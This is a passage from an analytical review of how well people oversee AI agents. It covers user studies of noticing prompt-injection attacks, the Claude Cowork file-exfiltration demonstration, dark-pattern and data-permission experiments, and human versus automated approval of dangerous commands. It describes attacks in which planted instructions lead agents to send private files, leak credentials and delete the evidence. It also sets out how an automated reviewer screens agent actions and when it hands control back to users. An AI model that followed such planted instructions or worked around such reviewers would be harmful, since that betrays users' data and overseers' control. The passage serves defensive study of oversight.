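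The abstract's claim that only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack understates how many did. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed one, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. It is also unclear why the disclaimer group was three times as large as the others. If the researchers recruited some of its members separately, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The difference between 8.6% and 25.0% is much too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but the unexplained imbalance makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the alert.

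The study doesn't provide a miss rate, because participants did not get a permission prompt to allow or deny the agent's actions. They worked with the agent and answered questions afterwards. Some may have noticed an oddity and accepted the result anyway. Others may have rejected a result without finding it suspicious, for instance by choosing a different candidate from the one the agent preferred.

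The study provides no false alarm rate either, because something was wrong in every task. Without harmless tasks, we cannot calculate d′ or tell how much the reminder and the alert made people better at recognising attacks and how much they just made people readier to say that something was odd. The rise in correct descriptions suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, unless people took those descriptions from the alert itself.

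The rates were low even though the questions probably pushed them up. "Unsure" counted as noticing, and participants could answer "yes" because of an oddity unrelated to the attack. Participants who had read about the attack in one task's questionnaire also had reason to be suspicious when the next questionnaire asked about anything unusual.

### Why the alert worked for some tasks and not for others

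The alert made a large difference in some tasks and a small one in others. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much effort it took to verify the agent's actions. Their paper discusses four tasks, and the last column of the table describes what a check would have involved, judging by how each attack worked.

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
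| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% | Read the letter |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% | Look up the citations |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% | Find the competitor's fare elsewhere |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% | Find a message and a reply that the agent has deleted |

If 60 people saw the alert, about 20 of them did each task. The rise to 40% for cover letters then means about eight people noticed something, compared with about three for email. A gap of five people could easily be due to chance.

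Comparing tasks within each set is more convincing because the same people did them. Participants who did the cover letter and transport tasks noticed a problem in 40% of the cover letter tasks but only 15% of the transport tasks. The web search and email tasks also shared participants. Across both sets, participants noticed a problem in about 18 of 40 tasks that were easy to check and six of 40 that were hard. This gap is unlikely to be chance, and differences between people cannot explain it. However, the researchers may have picked these four tasks because they illustrate the point well.

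The cover letter result also shows that people check little when nothing interrupts them. Anyone who reads an English letter can spot a German spelling in it without technical knowledge, but participants shown only a disclaimer reported something odd about 6% of the time. Some may have seen the word and thought it too trivial to mention, but the rise to 40% when something interrupted them suggests that many hadn't looked closely.

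Interrupting people could achieve much less in the email task. The attacker's message told the agent to collect personal details from other emails, send them in a reply, and delete both the message and the reply. By the time a participant looked, the most important evidence was gone from the mailbox. Li and colleagues describe this as a problem of mental effort, and say that people who cannot manage a detailed check fall back on guessing. But a reviewer cannot find a deleted email, however hard they try, unless the agent's trace, the record of its steps, is on the screen. Participants would have had a much easier question to answer if an alert had shown them the reply's recipient and contents before it was sent.

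The accountant's costliest mistakes are likely to resemble the email task more than the cover letter.

### Warnings that made people trust the agent more

Some participants trusted the agent more after seeing the reminder or the alert, although the agent had just deceived them. This was most common among people who saw one of these warnings and still missed the attack. One IT professional said the alert had made them more aware of potential threats, which "improved my overall sense of safety". Another participant praised the "thoughtful safeguards".

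These participants apparently took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. It is reasonable to feel safer in a building with smoke detectors, but an alert about suspicious output is more like a detector going off. Someone who dismisses the alert and sees nothing bad happen may conclude that the safeguard has dealt with the problem.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related danger. Explanations and displays of warmth can encourage people to hand work over to an agent "without supplying evidence that it is warranted". A generic warning has the same weakness, because the accountant can learn from it that somebody has thought about safety, but not whether this email is going to the right person.

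Participants who saw the alert rated the experience most pleasant, and Li and colleagues conclude that users welcome the interruption as a valuable safeguard. However, the highest average rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from people who saw the alert and missed the attack. Those who saw the alert and noticed a problem gave an average of 3.96. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to judge whether such an alert works.

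Catching an attack seems to make people warier. Among participants who saw the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious with agents in future. Participants stated this intention minutes after the event, and Li and colleagues did not check later whether it lasted. They nevertheless suggest using simulated attacks as training.

This caution may not last once an agent has been useful for months. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, that people become more cautious after encountering deceptive information from an AI system. But the same people come to trust the technology more when they see advantages in using it, and an agent that handles the overnight email every morning has obvious advantages.

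### How people missed the attacks

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues derive six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss an attack:

- They concentrate on the task and have no attention left for security.
- They check the first few results and trust the rest if these look right.
- They find the agent so useful that they disregard the risks.
- They take warnings and openness as evidence that the system is safe.
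- They assume that an agent that performs well is also secure.
- They become less careful after good experiences.

A student who followed the second pattern checked only the first few items to see if they matched, and said "if they did I trusted the bot". This shortcut makes sense for ordinary errors that affect all results alike, but it fails against an attack on a single item, such as one doctored résumé in a pile.

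Li and colleagues also propose that the patterns reinforce each other, as users discover how useful the agent is, check it less, and end up relying on it completely. This is plausible and agrees with older research on automation. But the evidence for this sequence consists of remarks by different people after less than half an hour of work, so it cannot show how any one person's habits develop. The researchers call for studies that last weeks or months.

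The strongest predictors of noticing an attack were how closely the agent's output matched participants' expectations and how much they trusted it during the task. With the disclaimer, 24.3% of those who found the output inconsistent with their expectations noticed an attack, compared with 6.9% of the others. Li and colleagues see this as support for a "security mindset" of healthy scepticism. However, participants reported their expectations and trust after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked about anything unusual, so noticing the problem may have caused the scepticism. A person who has spotted an invented citation will naturally say that the output did not meet expectations.

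Attitudes measured before the tasks avoid this difficulty, but they predicted much less. People who had rated themselves as good at spotting problems did no better than people who had not (8.0% against 8.9%). Self-reported checking made no difference either. Across the whole study, people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), but another comparison in the paper found no effect. Having heard of or experienced problems with AI systems was a more consistent predictor. Participants who had, or were unsure whether they had, noticed attacks 9.5% of the time, against 5.0% for those who had not.

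Employers should therefore not rely on employees' confidence to judge who will make a good reviewer. But even the better predictors only distinguish people who miss nearly all attacks from people who miss slightly fewer.

### The "expert's paradox"

Li and colleagues claim that experts did worse than everyone else, which they call the "expert's paradox". They attribute this to experts judging the quality of an agent's output while assuming that the agent itself is working properly. One participant, who trusted the AI with the logic of a program, said, "I just check for simple syntax errors."

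In the paper, "experts" or "domain professionals" are people with advanced IT or coding expertise. The three groups of professionals in the results add up to 119, the number of participants in IT and technical jobs. They are technical users, with no sign that they specialised in security. The remaining 184 people are the "general users", who apparently include the healthcare workers and the people in business and finance.

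The next table compares the two groups. The numbers of tasks are reconstructed from the percentages and group sizes in the paper.

| Warning | IT and technical workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

Technical workers noticed attacks less often in all three conditions, but the differences are small. If the two groups were equally good at noticing attacks, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would appear by chance about one time in four. Combining all three rows reduces this to about one in six. Both estimates treat each person's three tasks as independent, which probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

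Li and colleagues find the paradox most dramatic in the programming tasks. When the agent recommended a malicious package, none of the technical workers noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of general users. When it assessed a candidate's code, the rates were 9.1% and 13.5%. These percentages would fit groups of about 22 technical workers and 37 general users, so the larger gap would come from only three general users noticing something wrong with the package.

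With the disclaimer, participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. The paper presents this as further support for the paradox. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance in a single test, but the paper tested ten such factors, which makes a chance finding more likely. Education is also different from expertise in the task, since a doctorate in history doesn't train someone to read depression questionnaires.

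The study is evidence against the idea that technical expertise makes people much better at noticing attacks, but it doesn't establish that expertise makes them worse. In the largest group, technical workers were very unlikely to have had an advantage of more than a few percentage points. This fits F-Secure's finding that IT staff were no better than their colleagues at resisting phishing. Technical workers showed no advantage even in the programming tasks, although about 22 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

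### Doctors, accountants and newer attacks

Li and colleagues leave open whether the paradox holds in medicine, human resources or finance. Comparing the study's 24 healthcare workers with its other participants on the medical task could offer a hint, but the numbers would be tiny. A proper test would give many doctors a mix of correct and tampered reports and ask them to approve or reject each one. Their knowledge might make them suspicious of a wrong score, or they might find the agent's fluent summary medically sensible and never open the questionnaire. HAT-Lab gives reason to worry about the second possibility, because so many participants failed to make even easy checks.

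Attacks have also changed since the researchers chose GPT-4o. *AgentDojo* is a collection of test tasks for prompt injection, and *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten of them to test newer models. In one task, a user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. AgentDojo's standard attack replaces the subject line of the friend's payment with a fake message from the user asking the agent to send money to an outside account first. None of the models followed the attack's instructions in any of the ten tasks. The researchers had given the agents a set of rules, so the result may not apply to every product.

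Every model acted more often on instructions that appeared to come from other people in the user's life, such as a friend or someone who shared a document, than on the cruder attacks. If this pattern is general, the injections that still reach a reviewer will increasingly look like ordinary requests from people she knows. Judging them depends less on knowledge of computers than on knowing who is entitled to ask for what. The accountant knows that a client's assistant may request an invoice but not the payroll. She can use that knowledge only if the prompt shows her whose request the agent is carrying out.

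## Leaks of private data through office assistants and browser agents

On 12 January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent built on the same foundations as Claude Code but meant for office workers who do not program. The user connects a folder and describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads, edits and creates files in that folder. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker.

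PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a user with a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. The user adds a document from the internet that is supposed to help the agent with such files, then asks for an analysis. The document contains instructions that a human reader cannot see. Without ever asking for approval, the agent follows them and sends a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to an account that the attacker controls.

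PromptArmor staged the attack, which proves that such a leak was possible but not that it happened to anyone. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same weakness. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Anthropic's chatbot before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but had not fixed it.

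### What an office worker could have seen

Reading the document would not have revealed the instructions, because they were invisible. While the agent worked, the request that sent the file was inside an expandable box labelled "Running command". A user who opened the box would have seen code. The destination was on Cowork's list of approved internet addresses, so it might not have looked out of place even to someone who could read the command.

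A technical user might still have asked why an analysis involved sending a file anywhere, but a property expert probably could not have told that it did. She knows better than any programmer that a client's loan estimate must not go to a stranger, and she could have objected if she had seen a plain description of what was about to happen and had time to respond. Because the command ran without waiting for an answer, even a security specialist who opened the box might have been reading about a leak that had already happened.

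### The dispute over "suspicious actions"

Anthropic's help page advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, and to monitor the agent for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". On the day of the launch, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that it was unfair to ask this of people who do not program. Later, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), he described PromptArmor's attack as a creative workaround.

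PromptArmor agreed with him and added that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops.

Anthropic's warning helps only users who would recognise what it tells them to watch for, and PromptArmor's demonstration contained almost no sign of an attack that an office worker could recognise. The warning still has some merit. Willison himself thought Anthropic was being honest, since no developer can guarantee that every future attack will fail. Users also decide which folders to connect, and only they know exactly what they asked for.

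The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* overstates the contrast when it argues that users can learn to spot phishing but that ordinary people have no defence against these attacks. People can refuse to load documents from strangers, and the phishing experiments suggest that they are far from reliable at spotting phishing.

Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said that people with strong technical knowledge know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connections to other services, and may be more likely to recognise dangerous patterns (quoted in Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). Her point about precautions is more convincing than her point about recognising danger, because technical workers in the HAT-Lab study noticed attacks no more often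 than other people.

By February 2026, Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* also told users not to expect to check every command, but to look for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files or websites they had not mentioned, or a task growing beyond what they asked for. An accountant can recognise such patterns, for instance when the agent opens another client's folder. Looking for them would have helped little in PromptArmor's demonstration, because the agent read files that the user had asked it to analyse.

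The November 2026 version, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, keeps this advice and the phrase that Willison criticised. It recommends approving actions manually when a task involves sensitive files, an unfamiliar tool or steps that are hard to undo. It also warns that nobody can monitor scheduled tasks in real time, because they run even when the user's computer is off. The user remains responsible for everything the agent does on her behalf.

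Anthropic has repaired the leak. According to Apostol, the company confirmed in January that it planned to update the virtual machine, a sealed-off environment in which Cowork runs its commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, acknowledges the leak and describes the fix. Cowork now blocks requests to Anthropic's service unless they carry the current session's credentials, so the agent can no longer send files to someone else's account by that route.

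The same article largely concedes the critics' point about commands, saying that "a non-technical knowledge worker shouldn't be expected to judge" them and that administrators should set fixed limits where approval requires expertise the typical user lacks. Willison called the article a "fantastic overview".

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a similar leak through emails and Teams messages. Microsoft's agent could send these with automatic approval, so the user had no chance to review them first. An office worker can judge an email far more easily than a command, because an email has a named recipient and readable text.

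### Fine print and other traps on web pages

An agent that fills in web forms can also leak data when a page requests it. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and people on the same pages. The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as looking up a flight or booking a medical appointment, and added six kinds of trap to each, making 234 pages. Six agents attempted every page, and 39 people, recruited online in the United States, did six tasks each.

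In the fine-print attack, a long privacy policy popped up during the task. It contained instructions to hand over personal data that the task did not require, with a plausible justification such as identity verification. The attack succeeded against a person who accepted the policy and then entered the data. Other pages included an irrelevant field, such as one for a credit score on a flight lookup form, or had a paid membership already switched on.

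The table gives the share of cases in which each trap worked. Operator was OpenAI's browser agent. The other five agents used general models available in early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

| Trap | People | Operator | Other five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a privacy policy | 90% | 18% | 41–74% |
| Field for irrelevant personal data | 74% | 8% | 18–77% |
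| Link to a phishing page | 38% | 0% | 3–38% |
| Paid membership switched on in advance | 77% | 74% | 87–100% |
| Emotional appeal to buy a membership | 69% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Link that repeatedly freezes the page | 10% | 0% | 0–18% |

Thirty-eight of the 39 people accepted the malicious privacy policy, and 35 went on to enter the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents failed because they read the whole policy and gave its instructions too much weight, while people probably failed because they paid it little attention.

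Two of the figures for people are uncertain. The paper's text gives 36% instead of 77% for the membership switched on in advance, and 67% instead of 69% for the emotional appeal. The first discrepancy matters because people would have been much more careful than any of the agents at 36%, but about as bad as Operator at 77%.

Operator got its low scores while completing only 26–51% of the tasks, depending on the trap, whereas the people completed all of theirs. It often stopped or asked for confirmation when it met sensitive information, even when the task legitimately required that information. An agent this cautious passes many decisions back to its user, so its safety depends partly on how well she answers.

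The experiment may exaggerate how freely people give away data. Participants played a fictional person and received a list of that person's details, including a credit score and a health insurance number. Although they were told to treat the details as their own and avoid privacy violations, they may have assumed that they were supposed to enter the credit score in a field labelled "credit score". They also lost no money if they left a membership switched on.

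Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, and mention "widespread overtrust in agent outputs", but their participants filled in the forms themselves instead of overseeing an agent. The results show that people fall for many of the same traps as agents. The study did not test whether people would notice when an agent fell for one.

### Watching an agent at work

Several of the same researchers tested oversight more directly in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They built imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. These are manipulative designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as sharing data because a box is already ticked.

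The researchers first tested six agents once on each design. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0, three general models from 2024 and 2025, each avoided ten of the designs and fell for six. Operator fell for none, but it avoided only 11 by itself and stopped to ask the user what to do in the other five.

Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. The recordings spared them long waits. They did not know that the study was about manipulation. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

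The table shows how often people avoided each manipulation, next to what Operator did when it worked alone. Each figure for people is based on about 11 participants, so one person changes it by about nine percentage points.

| Design | People alone | People watching Operator | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
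| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Pressure to register an account | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided |
| Misleading choice that leads elsewhere | 70% | 92% | Avoided |
| False claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided |
| Eight other designs | 83–100% | 100% | Avoided |

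Tang and colleagues write that people did better in 14 of the 16 tasks when watching the agent, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Averaged over all the designs, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when watching the agent.

Operator accounts for part of that gain. If the recordings matched the earlier tests, people watching the agent could succeed on 11 of the designs by leaving it alone, and they did so 98% of the time. In the five cases where Operator stopped to ask, people had to decide for themselves. They avoided the manipulation about 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they did the same tasks alone. The pause apparently helped, but people still gave the wrong answer nearly half the time.

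Many watchers avoided manipulations they had not identified because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They faced no penalty for skipping a task. Every website had a manipulative design, so we cannot tell how many harmless tasks they would also have abandoned.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention to what it was doing, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then noticed on returning to the site that they might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

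The screen layout made this worse. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed rapid changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Users who are busy working out what the agent is doing have less attention left for checking whether the page is deceptive.

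In questionnaires, participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when watching an agent and 59% when working alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention. Both findings are compatible with the higher avoidance rates, because a person can stop an agent for the wrong reason and still prevent harm.

For the accountant, tunnelling would be most dangerous when the leak is outside the agent's current step. If she is watching it attach the right spreadsheet, she may not look at the second recipient already in the address line. She would also have to keep watching for much longer than the study's participants, who did half their tasks without an agent in sessions of about an hour. The study did not report participants' professions, and its shopping and social media tasks gave them little chance to use professional knowledge.

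### Permission to share unnecessary data

Watching an agent's every step takes time, so some products ask users the simpler question of whether the agent may share a particular piece of data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and excluded two. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and decided, in 20 requests, whether it could share data with tools for purposes such as travel, shopping, health and finance. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just once.

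Five of the 20 requests included data that the task did not need. Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and none gave the appropriate answer every time. They made these mistakes even though they had answered questions about their privacy concerns beforehand and every request came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

Participants also selected the data they thought the assistant would need, which allowed the researchers to compare what people believed with what they permitted.

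| Data | Shared when people thought it necessary | Shared when people thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Actually necessary | 89% | 67% |
| Actually unnecessary | 78% | 38% |

Recognising that data was unnecessary roughly halved the rate of sharing, from 78% to 38%. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% as a sign that many people believe an agent even when it is wrong, but it could equally mean that people did not know what the task required. Lack of knowledge is harder to use as an explanation for the 38%, because these people had judged the data unnecessary and shared it anyway.

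Some of this sharing was probably harmless. People gave unnecessary permission in 88.9% of cases involving the name of an online workspace, which is vague and rarely sensitive. They were warier of sensitive data, and even withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task needed them. The researchers defined "necessary" by listing what each imaginary tool required, so a cautious person could reasonably disagree with some of the researchers' classifications.

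Permission also varied by subject, with people giving permanent permission for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Those who had named travel as a privacy concern gave it for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% among all participants. Naming finance as a concern made almost no difference to decisions about financial data. Older people gave permanent permission less often. People who knew AI well or used it often shared more, so familiarity with AI is not a sign of caution.

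The participants were members of the public making decisions about personal data. A domain expert should find it easier to tell what a task in her field requires. An accountant knows which details belong in a tax return, and a doctor knows which parts of a record a specialist needs for a referral. The study suggests that this knowledge would help considerably but would not guarantee that the expert rejects an action that leaks data.

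Wu and colleagues propose using a model to predict such decisions so that people don't have to make them. Their model's predictions matched what people had chosen 85.1% of the time. If someone habitually shares too much, a model that is accurate in this sense would also share too much on their behalf.

### Which leaks a domain expert can judge

Domain experts can best spot a privacy leak when the screen names the record and the recipient, but people can still let a leak through when they can read these details. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) surveyed 300 people who reviewed agent actions containing privacy leaks, and concluded that they could not oversee the agent effectively. Their decisions reflected different priorities, ideas of harm and levels of trust in AI. Doctors and lawyers have professional rules about confidentiality, which might make their judgements more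 consistent, but the survey did not test this.

Some attacks also depend on false claims about the workplace. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. Its example is an email that pretends to follow up on a meeting about restructuring and asks the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In a test with one user request, the attack worked half the time. A personnel manager who read the email would know whether the meeting had taken place and whether her company had such a system, but she may have delegated reading her email to the agent.

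OpenAI addresses this by detecting when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. The product then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and requests her confirmation. The manager has to decide only whether these details should leave the company, and no longer has to find the deceptive email.

Spotting other leaks requires technical knowledge, and even that may not be enough. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports a study in which 15 people with backgrounds in computing, engineering and related subjects reviewed the instructions that accompany software. The texts contained commands that could make an agent leak private data, but the participants thought they were checking for clarity. Only 6.6% of responses expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous, and those did not identify the planted command. The group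 was small, and participants would have been more suspicious during a security audit, but people seldom audit such instructions when they read them.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine teamwork. One of its steps told the agent to read login credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The harmful step was visible to anyone who read the prompt closely and understood it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could access and where it could send data would have stopped the leak.

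If the instructions are hidden, as in the Cowork demonstration, a reviewer can catch only the resulting action, and only if the product shows it. A reviewer also learns little from a single approval prompt when an agent assembles private data over several steps that each look harmless.

An agent can also leak private data through the choices it makes. Suppose an agent knows that its user is pregnant and has to pick a free magazine on a shopping site. If it picks the one for expectant parents, the site can infer the pregnancy, even though the agent never typed the word. *AgentTell* (2026) tested situations like this with browser agents built on six models, including GPT-5.6. The agents were explicitly told to protect the user's privacy and could have completed the task by choosing a general option, but they chose the option matching the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the general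 option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% when they had no secret to reveal.

The user would see her agent pick a magazine that suits her. She would object only if she thought about what the choice reveals to the site, and nothing in her profession or on the screen would prompt her to do so.

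## Dangerous commands approved by coders

Unlike the accountant, a programmer can usually read the commands an agent proposes to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people doing programming work approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown anyway. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

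The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

### What the testers added to automated review

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
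|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a human reviewer and auto mode, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their decisions had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. This limits their value as a backup, since even a weak reviewer can be useful if she catches what the machine misses. The same commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous. One or two difficult commands could account for much of this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't list the commands, so this can't be checked.

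The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with auto mode running. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully, or might assume auto mode had already caught anything serious.

### Fewer blocks late in a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

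Habituation would produce such a decline, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been working faster and less carefully from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

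### Limits of the experiment

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Programmers might look more closely when a command could delete their own work. We also know little about the testers' skills. Anthropic calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them developers.

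Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to explain why auto mode would become the product's default. The post gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode, so we cannot calculate d′.

Other data from Anthropic show that people reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers denied harmless commands at that rate, which is a rough guess, their d′ was about 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for the students and volunteers who judged network alerts.

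### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single prompts, and Anthropic suggests from this contrast that many people approve prompts by reflex. The 3% rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer might reject even fewer.

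Users could also reject more plans without examining them more closely. According to Anthropic's documentation, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them say what the agent should change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more step would choose it. People who ask for a plan have also decided to review the work before it begins.

A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to each decision 3% of the time, as with single prompts, and rejects a plan if she objects to any part of it. If each plan has 16 independent decisions, she would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans.

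*Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, makes a similar distinction when it recommends that products let users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Plans may still be easier to judge than commands, since they describe the work as a whole and arrive before the agent has changed anything, but we can't tell from the two rejection rates how much that helps.

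Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, so in practice they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have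 been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

### A game in which players looked for threats

In Alex Wauters's browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. An August 2026 report on scalex.dev covered 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers.

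| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Plant a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Data exfiltration or running outside code | Install a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Read the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players were best at recognising dangerous commands whose wording shows the damage they would do. A command that displays a file looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what the file contains.

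The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever instructions the project's settings file stores under the name "analyze", so a reader can tell almost nothing from the command itself. The game displayed the stored instructions just above the prompt, including a part that sent data to an outside address. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. Many players apparently read only the command they had to approve.

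The players had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew some commands were threats, and their goal was to find them. A one-sentence instruction had a similar effect in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so players had constant reason to stay alert. The testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary prompts, while trying to finish a programming task. Players also lost points and a few seconds of playing time for mistakes, whereas the testers faced no penalty for a wrong approval.

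Expecting threats also makes people deny more harmless commands. Players blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time, and 59% of them blocked a switch to a company's internal package source. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands.

This greater readiness to deny could explain much of the gap between players and testers. Someone with a d′ of 0.8, the rough guess for the testers, could catch two-thirds of the threats if they also denied about 36% of the harmless commands. scalex.dev does not report the overall false alarm rate, so we cannot tell whether players were better at recognising threats or mainly more suspicious.

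The game provides some evidence that performance declines late in a session. When players are grouped by how many commands they completed, each group improved at first and then missed more threats towards the end. They may have been tired, or they may have hurried as time ran out. The players' professions are unknown, though the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

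### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a design in which the agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without a check. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

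The review starts with a quick check that flags anything doubtful. A slower check then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the harmless ones. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

Anthropic tested this version, which ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model, on its employees' use of Claude Code. This version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few overreach cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

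At these rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the 10 harmful actions in the invented workload of 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. About one in six of its denials would be correct, compared with one in 84 for the first invented reviewer. A mistaken denial by auto mode is also less disruptive, because the agent usually finds another route without waiting for a person.

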